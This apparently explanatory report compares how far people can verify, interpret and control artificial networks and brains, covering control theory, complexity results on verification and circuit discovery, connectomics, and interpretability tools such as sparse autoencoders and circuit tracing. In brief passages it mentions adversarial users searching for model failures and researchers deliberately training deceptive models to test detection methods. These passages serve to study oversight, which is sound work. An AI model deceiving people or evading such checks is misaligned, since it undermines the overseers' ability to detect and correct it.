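Kalman's test for controllability compares how a 1-euro payment changes the two balances if she made it just now and if she made it a year earlier. In setup A the effects are (1, 1) and (1, 2). The setup is controllable if neither pair is a multiple of the other. She can check this by multiplying crosswise and subtracting, and the result must not be 0. The test for observability applies the same check to the amounts that 1 euro in each account adds to this year's statement and to next year's. For larger systems, engineers put these amounts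 into a matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of independent rows or columns.

| Setup | Effect of a payment now and a year ago | Controllable? | Contribution to the statement now and next year | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) and (1, 2) | 1·2 − 1·1 = 1, yes | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1·0 − 0·1 = 0, no |
| B | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1·0 − 0·1 = 0, no | (1, 1) and (1, 2) | 1·2 − 1·1 = 1, yes |

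The bank planned both setups and every number in them is known, so both are white boxes in Wiener's sense. But nobody can steer setup B through its inputs. A bank clerk who could edit account 2 directly could clear the debt at once, but that would add a new input to the system.

The test can also be stricter than an operator needs. If account 2 lost half its value every year instead of doubling, setup B would still fail the test, but any debt in that account would soon be negligible. Setup A passes only because the two accounts grow at different rates. If both doubled, the effects would be (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the difference between the balances would double every year whatever she paid.

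If both accounts start at zero, the statements in A and B are identical, because each shows the sum of the payments so far. A single account without interest would also give the same statements. Kalman proved that an experimenter who starts with a system at rest can learn from its inputs and outputs only about the part that is both controllable and observable. His example is a circuit with a coil and a capacitor. The voltage changes the sum of the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge, but the current reveals only their difference, which the voltage cannot change, so from outside the circuit behaves like a plain resistor.

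These results apply to linear systems, in which doubling every input and every starting value doubles every output. Neuroscientists have applied the tests to maps of brains, but brains and artificial networks are not linear. In 1963 Kalman wrote that nothing was known about identifying nonlinear systems in this way.

### Control without an explanation

An engineer can also control something without knowing what is inside it. For example, to make a sealed pump deliver 20 litres a minute, she can read a flow meter each minute and turn a dial up by half the shortfall or down by half the excess.

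If each notch on the dial adds 1 litre, the flow goes from 0 to 10, 15 and 17.5 and keeps approaching 20. If each notch adds 3 litres, it goes from 0 to 30, 15, 22.5 and 18.75, and also settles at 20. The rule works for both pumps, so she doesn't need to know which one she has. But if each notch adds 5 litres, the flow swings between 0 and 50 forever. The rule also fails if turning the dial up reduces the flow, since every correction then makes the error worse. So she needs to know that turning the dial up increases the flow, and by less than 4 litres a notch, but not how the pump works.

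A well-known theorem seems to imply that she needs much more. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, the psychiatrist who had described the sealed box, published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". In their setup the world is in one of several states, a regulator chooses an action, and the two together determine an outcome. They call a regulator good if the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure variation by entropy, which is 0 if the outcome is always the same.

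For example, a regulator might control the temperature of a room:

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 °C | 10 °C | 0 °C |
| Warm | 30 °C | 20 °C | 10 °C |

A regulator that heats in cold weather and does nothing in warm weather keeps the room at 20 °C. If it sometimes did nothing in cold weather, the room would sometimes be at 10 °C and the outcomes would vary more. Conant and Ashby prove that, in general, a best regulator gets one outcome from each state of the world. If one state led to two outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever of the two was already more common overall. A best regulator might still alternate between two actions that have the same result, but the simplest one doesn't, so it has one fixed action for each state. In the theorem, "model" means only this fixed matching of actions to states.

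Critics object that this result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The regulator in the proof observes the weather directly, so it does not have to remember or infer anything. If one action suited all weather, a regulator that always did the same thing would count as a model. The theorem also ignores whether the outcome is the desired one. A regulator that does nothing in cold weather and cools in warm weather keeps the room at 10 °C, and by Conant and Ashby's measure it is just as good as one that keeps it at the desired temperature. The theorem does not cover the pump rule, because the rule can correct an error only after detecting it.

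The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out objections of this kind in 2021 and proved a stronger version. Suppose a regulator must store its observations before it learns which task it will face. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest record that lets it do its best contains the probability of every state of the world. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a related result for linear systems in 1976. If a controller keeps meeting its target exactly even when the system's parameters change slightly, it must contain a model of whatever generates the targets and disturbances. For a constant target, this model can be as simple as a dial that stays where the controller left it.

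None of these theorems shows that a person must understand a system's internals to control it, so they are consistent with Belrose's view that gradient descent can control a system without that understanding. But the engineer had a great advantage because her meter measured exactly what she wanted.

### What testing from outside can settle

Without such a meter, operators have to rely on tests. In 1956 Edward Moore, an American mathematician, asked what experiments can reveal about a machine with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the output depends on the state.

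Suppose a sealed box has two buttons and a lamp. The lamp might never light, or it might light after a secret sequence of presses. If a tester tries every sequence of 10 presses and the lamp stays dark, the secret sequence could still be 11 presses long. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have given the same results.

Testing can settle the matter if she knows the maximum number of states the box can have. A box that recognises a code of 11 presses must keep track of how much of the code it has seen, which takes at least 12 states. If the box has at most 4 states and she can reset it, she only needs to try all 64 sequences of 6 presses, because any two such boxes that agree on all of these agree on every sequence. For 10 states she needs to try all 262,144 sequences of 18 presses, and for 100 states the number of sequences has 60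 digits.

Even then, as with Ashby's relays, she learns only what the box does. Moore showed that if a machine can reach every one of its states from any other, then among the machines that behave like it, exactly one has the fewest states. Kalman remarked that this theorem and his own express the same abstract facts in different mathematics.

An artificial network on a computer also has a finite number of states, but far too many for tests like these. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a guarantee from outside may require trying every possible input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ texts of ten words. At a billion texts a second, trying them all would take about 30 trillion years.

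Random tests can still put a likely upper limit on how often a model fails. If 3,000 randomly chosen texts cause no failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 texts chosen in the same way would cause one. This limit is useful if the model's users write similar texts, but it is of little use against a user who is searching for a failure.

### What full access can settle

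A person who has a system's complete description can prove some things about its behaviour without trying every input, but not everything. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that if some programs' behaviour has a given property and others' does not, no program can correctly decide in every case, from a program's code, whether its behaviour has that property.

For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print "apple". For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "apple". The new program prints "apple" only if P finishes, so the checker could also tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P. So no such checker can exist, even if it can read every line of the code.

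Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to an artificial network, because the network computes each output in a fixed number of steps and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. A checker could in principle run the network on every input. The theorem also does not rule out proving something about one particular program.

The impossibility returns if a network's output becomes its next input, with no limit on the number of rounds. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that a network only four units wide can imitate any computer program this way, so no method can always decide whether such a network will ever produce an output in a given range. The proof relies on storing the program's memory in the digits of a few numbers, which may need unlimited precision, whereas real computers round. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space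 Models* (2025) reports a similar result for another kind of network. A language model also reads back the text it has written, but only up to a maximum length.

For a network that runs once, the obstacle is time. The small textbook network from the beginning shows what a proof looks like. It computes h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and output = h1 − 2·h2. Suppose the inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, including fractions, and someone claims that the output never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many inputs in theory, so no list of tests would prove this. But each middle unit is either off, giving 0, or on, giving its sum:

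- If h2 is off, x1 + x2 is at most 1, and the output is equal to it.
- If h2 is on, x1 + x2 is at least 1, and the output is 2 − (x1 + x2), which is at most 1.

Two cases are enough here because h1 is always on, except for the input where both sums are at or below 0 and the output is 0. In general, n such units can have up to 2^n combinations of on and off, or about 10^90 for 300 units.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. An input that breaks the property is easy to confirm once someone supplies it, but no known method always finds such an input, or rules it out, in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, the formula 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) gives 1 if at least one of two on-off inputs is on.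 A network can add up hundreds of conditions like this one, some with inputs reversed, so checking whether its output can reach the maximum means checking whether the puzzle has a solution.

Problems that arise in practice can be easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues also wrote a program that decides whether a unit is on or off only when it has to, and in their experiments it could ignore many of the units. They tested it on 45 networks of 300 units each, which make up a prototype system for keeping drones from colliding with other aircraft. The program proved, for instance, that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

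Bournez and colleagues show that checking a network only four units wide is still NP-complete if it can have many layers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the resulting choice between complete methods, which always reach an answer but may take exponentially long, and faster methods, which sometimes reach none.

A fast method might track only the range of each unit. In the textbook network, h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −2 and 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove that the output stays at or below 1, because tracking each range separately loses the fact that h1 can be 2 only when h2 is 1.

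### The cost of finding a circuit

Interpretability researchers often want to know which part of a network produces a behaviour. They look for a circuit, a small set of units that reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that deciding whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even if the circuit has to match the network on only one input. If it has to match on all inputs, the problem is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means searching for an input on which it fails. The problem remains hard if the network has few layers, or if researchers settle for a circuit guaranteed to be nearly as small as possible.

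A circuit that gives the right answer on one example may not do so on all of them. The textbook network, for instance, gives 1 when exactly one input is on. In that case h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so h1 alone gives the right answer, as it does when both inputs are off. A researcher who tested only these three cases might conclude that h1 is the whole circuit, but with both inputs on, h1 alone gives 2 instead of 0. Adolfi and colleagues think such differences partly explain why circuits found in real networks can look faithful on the tested examples and fail on others.

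Some easier questions are still worth asking. A researcher can remove units one at a time until the answer to a given input changes, then put the last one back. With 300 units, this takes at most 300 removals. The remaining circuit is sufficient for that input and contains one unit it cannot do without, though some of the others may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal, and they think an existing program for finding circuits gives interesting results in some cases because it is well suited to this easier problem. Finding units that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another is also easy, since it requires only recording.

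*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, challenges the belief that "full observability and perturbability" (read and write access) make artificial networks a shortcut to understanding. Its proofs show that neither kind of access makes the smallest circuit easy to find in general.

The results are about worst cases, and trained networks might have a structure that makes them easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits researchers find can change substantially when they replace their example inputs with equivalent ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers an automated method for finding circuits with provable guarantees.

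Brains would probably be no easier to analyse than artificial networks, even if people had the same access to them. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) treats the search for the smallest circuit in an abstract model of biological neurons as similarly hard. Artificial networks therefore have no theoretical advantage over brains in this search, although researchers can at least run the easier searches on them.

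### Reaching a state and choosing one

A researcher with write access to a network has a separate input for every internal value, so she can put the network in any state without calculating anything. In Kalman's terms, write access makes the network completely controllable and read access makes it completely observable. Belrose and Pope are right that nobody has this kind of access to a brain.

But the owner of the two bank accounts knew which balances she wanted, whereas a developer who wants an honest model can write any weights but doesn't know which ones would make it honest. Gradient descent finds weights that do well on the training cases, and the theorems about testing and checking apply to everything else the model might do. For example, anyone with write access could fix the tiny network that gave −1 when a sensor failed, but they would first have to think of the faulty sensor or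 prove something about a range of inputs that includes it.

Anyone verifying a large model would also have to state the property to prove. Katz and colleagues could state theirs because their network receives the other aircraft's distance and course as numbers. Nobody has written "does what its operators intend" as a condition on a language model's inputs and outputs, so even a checker with unlimited time would have no complete statement of reliable control to check.

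## What experiments can read and change in brains

Neuroscientists can read and change parts of a brain, and in very small animals they can reach a large share of it, but nobody can set a whole brain to a chosen state. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to copy brains in software, defines a "whole-brain" recording as one that follows at least 90% of the neurons at once. By that standard, nobody has yet recorded the whole brain of any animal at single-neuron resolution.

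The largest recordings use calcium imaging. Calcium flows into neurons when they are active, so biologists alter an animal's genes to make its neurons glow when this happens, and film the glow through a microscope. The method is slow. In 2023 Atanas and colleagues filmed about 150 neurons in the heads of freely crawling worms for 16 minutes per worm, at only 1.7 measurements a second. Electrodes can time each pulse to a thousandth of a second, but they reach far fewer cells, all near the probe. Brain scanners cover a whole human brain but can't distinguish single neurons.

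Biologists have to kill an animal to map the connections in its brain. They cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The table shows how far both kinds of reading have progressed.

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at once | Connections mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About half | All, in about ten individuals |
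| Adult fruit fly | About 139,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands | The whole brain |
| Mouse | Roughly 100 million | About 1 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 61 to 99 billion | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In the human sample, people have fully checked the computer's tracing for only 104 of about 16,000 cells. The human recording figure is an upper estimate. The densest electrode probes can follow several thousand neurons, and 6,000 would be about 1 in 10 million even if the brain has only 61 billion neurons. Doctors record single neurons in people only during medical treatment and in tiny areas.

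Mapping is getting cheaper, partly because AI does much of the tracing. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At that price, a human brain would still cost more than $6 trillion, and the images would take up over 2,000 times as much storage as those of a mouse brain. Mineault and colleagues think simulations detailed enough to reproduce a brain's physical workings are probably many years away. The claim that brains are closed to us is therefore right about people and mice but much less true of the worm, so we can use the worm to learn how much more access would help.

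### What a connectome leaves out

The small textbook network shows why a wiring diagram might not be enough. The original and altered versions have the same six connections and differ only in the strength of one, yet they do different jobs. Someone with only the wiring diagram could not tell which job the network does. Mistaking a strength of −2 for 2 would lead them to expect an output of 4 when both inputs are on, but the real output is 0.

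Biologists can estimate a synapse's strength from its size in electron microscope images, but the images don't show which chemical a neuron releases, which receptors the next neuron has, or how easily that neuron fires. In the worm, the same chemical can excite one neuron and inhibit another, so biologists don't know whether most connections excite or inhibit the next neuron (Towlson, Vértes and colleagues, 2018, *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework*). Neurons also communicate without synapses. The worm's genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift to distant neurons and change how they behave for seconds or hours.

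Biologists can give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then switch them on or off with a beam of light, a technique called optogenetics. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used it to switch on neurons in the head of the worm C. elegans one after another while filming the responses of the others. This let them measure how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the worm's wiring diagram predicted, because some travelled outside the synapses.

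The first complete map of the worm's connections appeared in 1986. The OpenWorm project has been building a simulation from such maps since 2011. Its virtual worm can crawl but does not yet learn or find food by smell. Its builders had to guess many of the neurons' electrical properties because researchers have directly measured few worm neurons. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a study of how the worm's wiring relates to its activity, reports that the exact relationship "remains unresolved". Still, models based on the fly's connectome have correctly predicted which neurons respond during feeding and grooming, even though they leave out most of the chemistry.

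### Changing a brain

Optogenetics is the most precise of the common ways to change brain activity. In a transparent worm, researchers can aim light at a single neuron. In a mouse, they can target one type of neuron in a chosen place, but they have to get the gene that makes cells respond to light into those neurons and usually deliver the light through a fibre. Doctors rarely use the method in people because it requires altering genes.

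In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant a thin electrode that sends out more than a hundred electrical pulses a second, affecting every cell and fibre within a few millimetres. Frances Weaver and colleagues compared it with the best available drug treatment in 255 people with advanced Parkinson's disease. They reported in 2009 that, after six months, patients with electrodes had gained an average of 4.6 hours a day in which they could move well, while those on drug treatment had gained none. Serious complications were more common with surgery.

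Transcranial magnetic stimulation needs no surgery, because a coil held against the head produces brief magnetic pulses that cause electrical currents in the surface of the brain beneath it. The affected area is a centimetre or more across, so it contains millions of neurons. In a trial that Mark George and colleagues published in 2010, 14.1% of patients with depression recovered after several weeks of real stimulation, compared with 5.1% of those who received a convincing imitation.

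Doctors can use both treatments without fully understanding why they work. A neurologist adjusts the pulses until the patient's tremor stops. But she can adjust only a few settings, such as pulse strength and frequency, and she can't set the strength of an individual synapse. Researchers can now use gradient descent to fit simulated brains to recordings, but nobody can apply the resulting values to the animal's brain.

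### Predicting which worm neurons matter

A wiring diagram without connection strengths can still be useful if the question is simple enough. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2017), Yan, Vértes and colleagues asked which neurons a worm needs to control its muscles when it crawls away from a gentle touch. In engineering, a system is controllable if its inputs can drive it to any chosen state. Yan's team applied this definition only to the muscles.

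A signal can reach a muscle without controlling it independently of other muscles. Suppose one neuron drives two muscles that react equally fast, but the second reacts twice as strongly. The second muscle then always contracts twice as much as the first, so the worm can't move one without the other unless it has a second independent signal. In general, four independent signals cannot separately control five muscles.

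Yan's map contained 279 neurons and 95 muscles. The calculation used only which connections exist, treating their strengths as unknown, and showed that a worm can control 89 muscles independently. The team then deleted each of the 103 classes of neurons from the map, one at a time, and recalculated. Most deletions changed nothing, but nine reduced the number of muscles the worm could control independently. Biologists already knew that eight of these classes were involved in movement. The ninth was a single neuron called PDB, which nobody had linked to movement. PDB and four other neurons pass signals to a group of seven muscles. The worm can control five of the seven independently, but only four without PDB.

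To test this, the team killed PDB with a laser in 43 worms and put 35 others through the same procedure without killing the neuron. Worms usually make their sharpest turns towards the belly. In the worms that kept PDB, 81.9% of the sharpest turns were towards the belly, compared with 63.8% in the worms without it.

The team also made predictions about six similar neurons, DD01 to DD06. According to the calculation, killing any one of the last three should affect movement, but killing any one of the first three should not. Killing DD04 or DD05 did reduce tail movement, while killing DD02 or DD03 made no detectable difference. The evidence for DD03 is weaker because only 21 worms had lost it, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

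The team made these predictions about animals from a map that lacked most of the chemistry. Towlson, who worked on both papers, and her colleagues point out that the method identifies neurons that matter but not what they do. It also missed some, such as the RIV neurons, whose removal clearly affects turning. The original map combined five different worms, which could have introduced errors, but the main predictions stayed the same when the team randomly deleted about 14% of the weaker connections, so errors of that kind probably don't explain the result.

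### Steering a human brain from one region

Two years earlier, Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2015) had applied control theory to people in *Controllability of structural brain networks*. They scanned eight adults three times each, divided each brain into 234 regions, and estimated how many nerve fibres connect each pair of regions. They treated the brain as a linear system, in which activity spreads along these fibres in fixed proportions, and asked whether an input to a single region could bring the whole brain to any chosen state.

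In theory, the brain could be controlled through one region, but the energy needed made this impossible in practice. The calculation gives a number for each direction in which the brain's activity can change, and the energy needed is 1 divided by that number. If the number is 0.25, for example, a change of one unit takes 4 units of energy. The number was at least 1 for the easiest direction. For the hardest, it averaged 2.5 × 10⁻²³, so the same change would take about 4 × 10²² units. Gu's team wrote that the brain is extremely hard to control through one region.

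They also found that regions with many strong connections could easily move the brain to many nearby states, while weakly connected regions were better at moving it to states that are difficult to reach. They suggested that different brain networks therefore have different roles in controlling thought.

In *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis on four other sets of brain scans and disagreed with most of it. They could not distinguish the computed values for the hardest direction from 0, and if the true value is exactly 0, no amount of energy is enough. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so a result of 10⁻²³ next to 1 could easily be a rounding error. When they shuffled the connections at random, they found the same relationship between a region's connections and its controllability. They needed to drive between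 16% and 28% of the regions to control the whole network with a reasonable amount of energy.

In a reply, *RE: Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* (2019), Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett cited a proof, which avoids the tiny numbers, that networks with this pattern of connections are controllable from any single region for almost all possible connection strengths. They also pointed out that the 16% to 28% range depends on an arbitrary limit on energy. But they accepted that brains are "practically uncontrollable from one region".

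Suweis, Tu and colleagues (2019) answered in *Brain Controllability* that only practical control matters to doctors. They added that a linear model is accurate only for small changes, just as a spring stretches in proportion to a gentle pull but bends out of shape under a very strong one. A huge input would push the brain far outside the model's accurate range, so the model can't show what the input would do. The two groups also disagreed about whether brains differ from random networks in this respect. Suweis's team showed that the answer depends on how researchers assign strengths to the random connections.

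The critics are right about what this means for treatment. Two of Gu's three measures of a region's influence also follow its total connection strength so closely (correlations of 0.91 and −0.99) that they add little to it. In 2018 Medaglia and colleagues reported that a region's controllability was related to how magnetic stimulation affected people's performance on language tasks, but Suweis's team asks whether connection strength alone would explain this. *A complex network perspective on brain disease* (2025) still described many such studies as based on "rather unrealistic hypotheses".

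Sale, Coraggio and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes*, found another problem with average energy. They compared two ways of choosing which regions to drive in 70 human brains. The average energy differed by only about 0.2%, and this difference shrank as they divided the brain more finely. But one choice made it easier to reach states with a lot of activity in visual areas, while the other favored states involving movement and association areas. The average could therefore mislead a doctor who wanted to produce a particular state.

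Yan's team succeeded partly because they asked about a particular touch and particular muscles. When Towlson and colleagues looked instead for neurons that could control the worm's entire nervous system, they found the results hard to interpret. They suggest that researchers studying human brains should also choose precise aims, such as steering one region away from epileptic activity.

### A chip that researchers could read completely

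Neuroscientists often assume that enough data would let them understand the brain. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. The chip is a white box in both Wiener's and the cryptographers' senses, since engineers built it to a plan and researchers can read and change everything in it. People also understand it, and computer science students learn how such chips work.

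Enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the circuits and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors, which are tiny switches. They used this wiring map, or connectome, and the known behaviour of a transistor to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

An automatic analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, much as neuroscientists sort neurons. But the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the groups reflected how the transistors were connected. Jonas and Kording found the patterns interesting, but they didn't help explain how the chip computes.

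They also disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might damage parts of a brain, and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors left all three games able to start, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Disabling any of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game happens to need a particular sum that the others don't. A researcher who saw only which games stopped might wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

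Yan's experiments have the same limitation. Killing PDB showed that the worm needs it for normal turns, but didn't show what it computes. But Yan's team had predicted the effect from a theory, while Jonas and Kording simply tried every transistor.

Other analyses, such as looking for transistors that respond to particular events, also found patterns but no explanation. Jonas and Kording concluded that unlimited data would not be enough to understand the brain with current methods. Their result is strong evidence that full read and write access does not guarantee human understanding. It is weaker evidence about brains, because a chip has no spare parts that take over from damaged ones, and each game uses most of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single calculation. The result also depends on the methods,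 since an engineer who knows what an adding circuit looks like could find one in the same wiring diagram.

### Testing the methods on artificial networks

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed testing the tools on these networks instead of a chip. Artificial networks resemble brains more than a chip does, because they consist of many simple units that learn, and some of them predict activity in the brain's visual areas quite well.

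The chip's workings are in textbooks, but nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because people who know the right answer may convince themselves that a method led them to it, and may prefer methods that find the kind of answer they expect. Rather than compare an explanation with a textbook, researchers should use it to predict the result of a new experiment, which is close to this report's definition of human understanding. Lindsay grades a method's results on four levels: nothing useful, a vague intuition, a testable idea, and a prediction that an experiment confirms.

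Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits in blurred or speckled pictures. A neuroscientist's method might separate its activity into patterns that depend on the digit and patterns that depend on the kind of distortion. If the method has separated them correctly, removing the distortion patterns should leave the network at least as good at recognising digits. She can test this within minutes. She usually couldn't do the same test in an animal, because she would need to remove a pattern spread over thousands of neurons without changing anything else.

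The paper is a proposal and reports no such tests, but it cites earlier ones. For decades, neuroscientists looked for neurons that respond strongly to one thing, such as lines at a certain angle, and assumed that these were especially important. Experiments on artificial networks found that such units often matter much less than expected, and that networks with more of them can perform worse. Neuroscientists probably made this assumption partly because for a long time they could record only one neuron at a time.

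Methods that study noise or brain waves are harder to test on artificial networks, since most have neither. A method that works on a network could still fail on a brain. But researchers have every measurement of a network, so if a method fails there, missing data can't be the reason. Lindsay concludes that recording technology "was never the only bottleneck" in neuroscience.

### Brains and networks as research subjects

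Artificial networks are still much easier to experiment on, partly because neurons are noisy. A neuron that responds to a picture with 20 pulses on average might produce 14 one time and 27 the next. If its responses typically vary by 5 pulses, a neuroscientist needs about 100 repetitions to know the average to within half a pulse, and the animal may get tired or bored before the last one. Artificial networks normally don't have this problem. Chatbots vary their answers because a program picks each word partly at random, but a researcher can make the program reuse the same random numbers.

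Researchers also can't restore an animal to an earlier state the way they can restore a network. A neuron killed with a laser can't be brought back. Mapping a brain's connections destroys the brain, so researchers can't use the finished map, called a connectome, to plan another experiment on the same animal. They need recordings and a connectome from the same individual to work out how wiring produces activity, but they very rarely have both.

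Yan's team had to compare one group of worms with another because they couldn't copy a worm. Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses, so the team needed dozens in each group to distinguish the effect of the missing neuron from ordinary variation. With an artificial network, a researcher can copy the file, switch off one unit in the copy and give both the same input. Any difference in the output is due to that unit. Other laboratories can check the result on exactly the same network.

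What a researcher learns about one artificial neural network may apply only to that network. If a company trains a new model from different random starting weights, the unit that detected digits in the old model may do something else in the new one, and researchers may have to look for the digit detector again. Human brains have largely the same layout, so surgeons can treat thousands of Parkinson's patients by placing electrodes in the same small region.

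Ethics also limits what neuroscientists can do. They put electrodes into people's brains only if the patients need them for medical reasons, and animal experiments require approval. AI researchers can damage an artificial neural network in many ways. They can also train a model to deceive people and check whether their methods detect it, whereas neuroscientists would not be allowed to raise a child to be deceitful for the same purpose.

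## How much of a network people can now explain

In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau says that being able to read the signals inside artificial networks gives researchers an "embarrassment of data". The hard part is finding out what information those signals carry and which of it the network uses.

The obvious place to start is a single unit, usually called a neuron. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, collects those that activate the unit most, and looks for what they share. If they all contain dogs, the unit probably detects dogs.

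### Units that seem to mix unrelated things

The best-known failure of this method is a unit in Inception v1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it as an example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. The method seemed to work even less well on language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) reported how well a rater could say what each unit in a small language model detects, on a scale up to 14. The median unit scored 0 because the rater could not even form a guess.

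The leading explanation was a theory called superposition. It holds that a network needs more concepts than it has units, so it stores each concept as a pattern across several units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two units that represent five concepts. One way to do it is to space the concepts evenly around a circle:

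| Concept | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Boat | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Tuesday | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit A is positive for dogs, apples and Tuesdays, so anyone who looks at A alone will call it polysemantic. A later unit can still detect apples by multiplying A by 0.31 and B by 0.95 and adding the products. An apple gives 1, and none of the other four concepts gives more than 0.31. This fails if a dog and a heart appear together, because their values add up to 0.19 for A and 0.59 for B, which gives 0.62 for "apple" and only 0.19 each for "dog" and "heart". A network can therefore pack concepts this way only if few of them occur at once.

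The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that researchers observe polysemantic units, and that superposition is a theory about their cause, though other causes are possible. A commenter there imagines someone studying a gauge that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. The gauge seems to measure two unrelated things, but a physicist would recognise that it measures only entropy.

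### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the right explanation, researchers have to separate the features that share units before they can label them. Many do this by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activations.

For the two units above, the autoencoder could have five units of its own, which researchers call features. Each feature multiplies A and B by the numbers in one row of the table, adds the products, subtracts 0.31 and turns a negative result into 0. If the input is a dog, A is 1 and B is 0, so the dog feature is 0.69 and the other four are 0. The second half of the autoencoder then rebuilds A and B by multiplying 0.69 by 1.45 and by each number in the dog row, which gives 1 and 0 again.

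Gradient descent finds the numbers in the table by reducing a penalty for rebuilding A and B wrongly and for using many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, as they had tried to do with the original units. This worked much better for features in Anthropic's 2023 study, where the median feature scored 12 out of 14.

Researchers can also use features to change a model. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude. When researchers boosted it, Claude brought up the bridge in its answers no matter how irrelevant it was, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

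But an autoencoder never rebuilds the activations of a large model perfectly, and what it leaves out is evidently important. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a language model continues its calculation from the rebuilt values, its predictions usually become as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The usual quality scores can also mislead, because autoencoders find describable features even in untrained networks with random weights.

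### Tracing a circuit

A label for a feature does not show how the network uses it. Circuit tracing tries to show this by following one output back through the network. The small textbook network that detects whether exactly one input is on is a simple example. When both inputs are on, its output is 0. The unit h1 is 2 and adds 2 to the output, while h2 is 1 and, through its weight of −2, subtracts 2. Each input adds 1 to h1. A diagram of these contributions explains the 0, because h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 detects that both are on and cancels the count.

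In a language model, researchers do this with features in place of the original units. They run the model on one prompt and note which features are active. A program then calculates how much each active feature adds to later features and to the score of the next word, and drops the small contributions. The remaining contributions form a diagram, which researchers can test by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

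Anthropic published results from this method in March 2025. Its researchers gave Claude a line of verse about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Claude added a line ending in "rabbit". According to TIME, they found that Claude had already represented words rhyming with "grab it" at the break between the lines, and that it built the second line towards "rabbit". They had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

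The "rabbit" finding is part of the kind of explanation that Byrnes thought in 2023 might take decades. But it covers one prompt, and a circuit that fits one example may fail on another. The finding is also subject to the autoencoder's errors, because the features are only a substitute for the model's own units.

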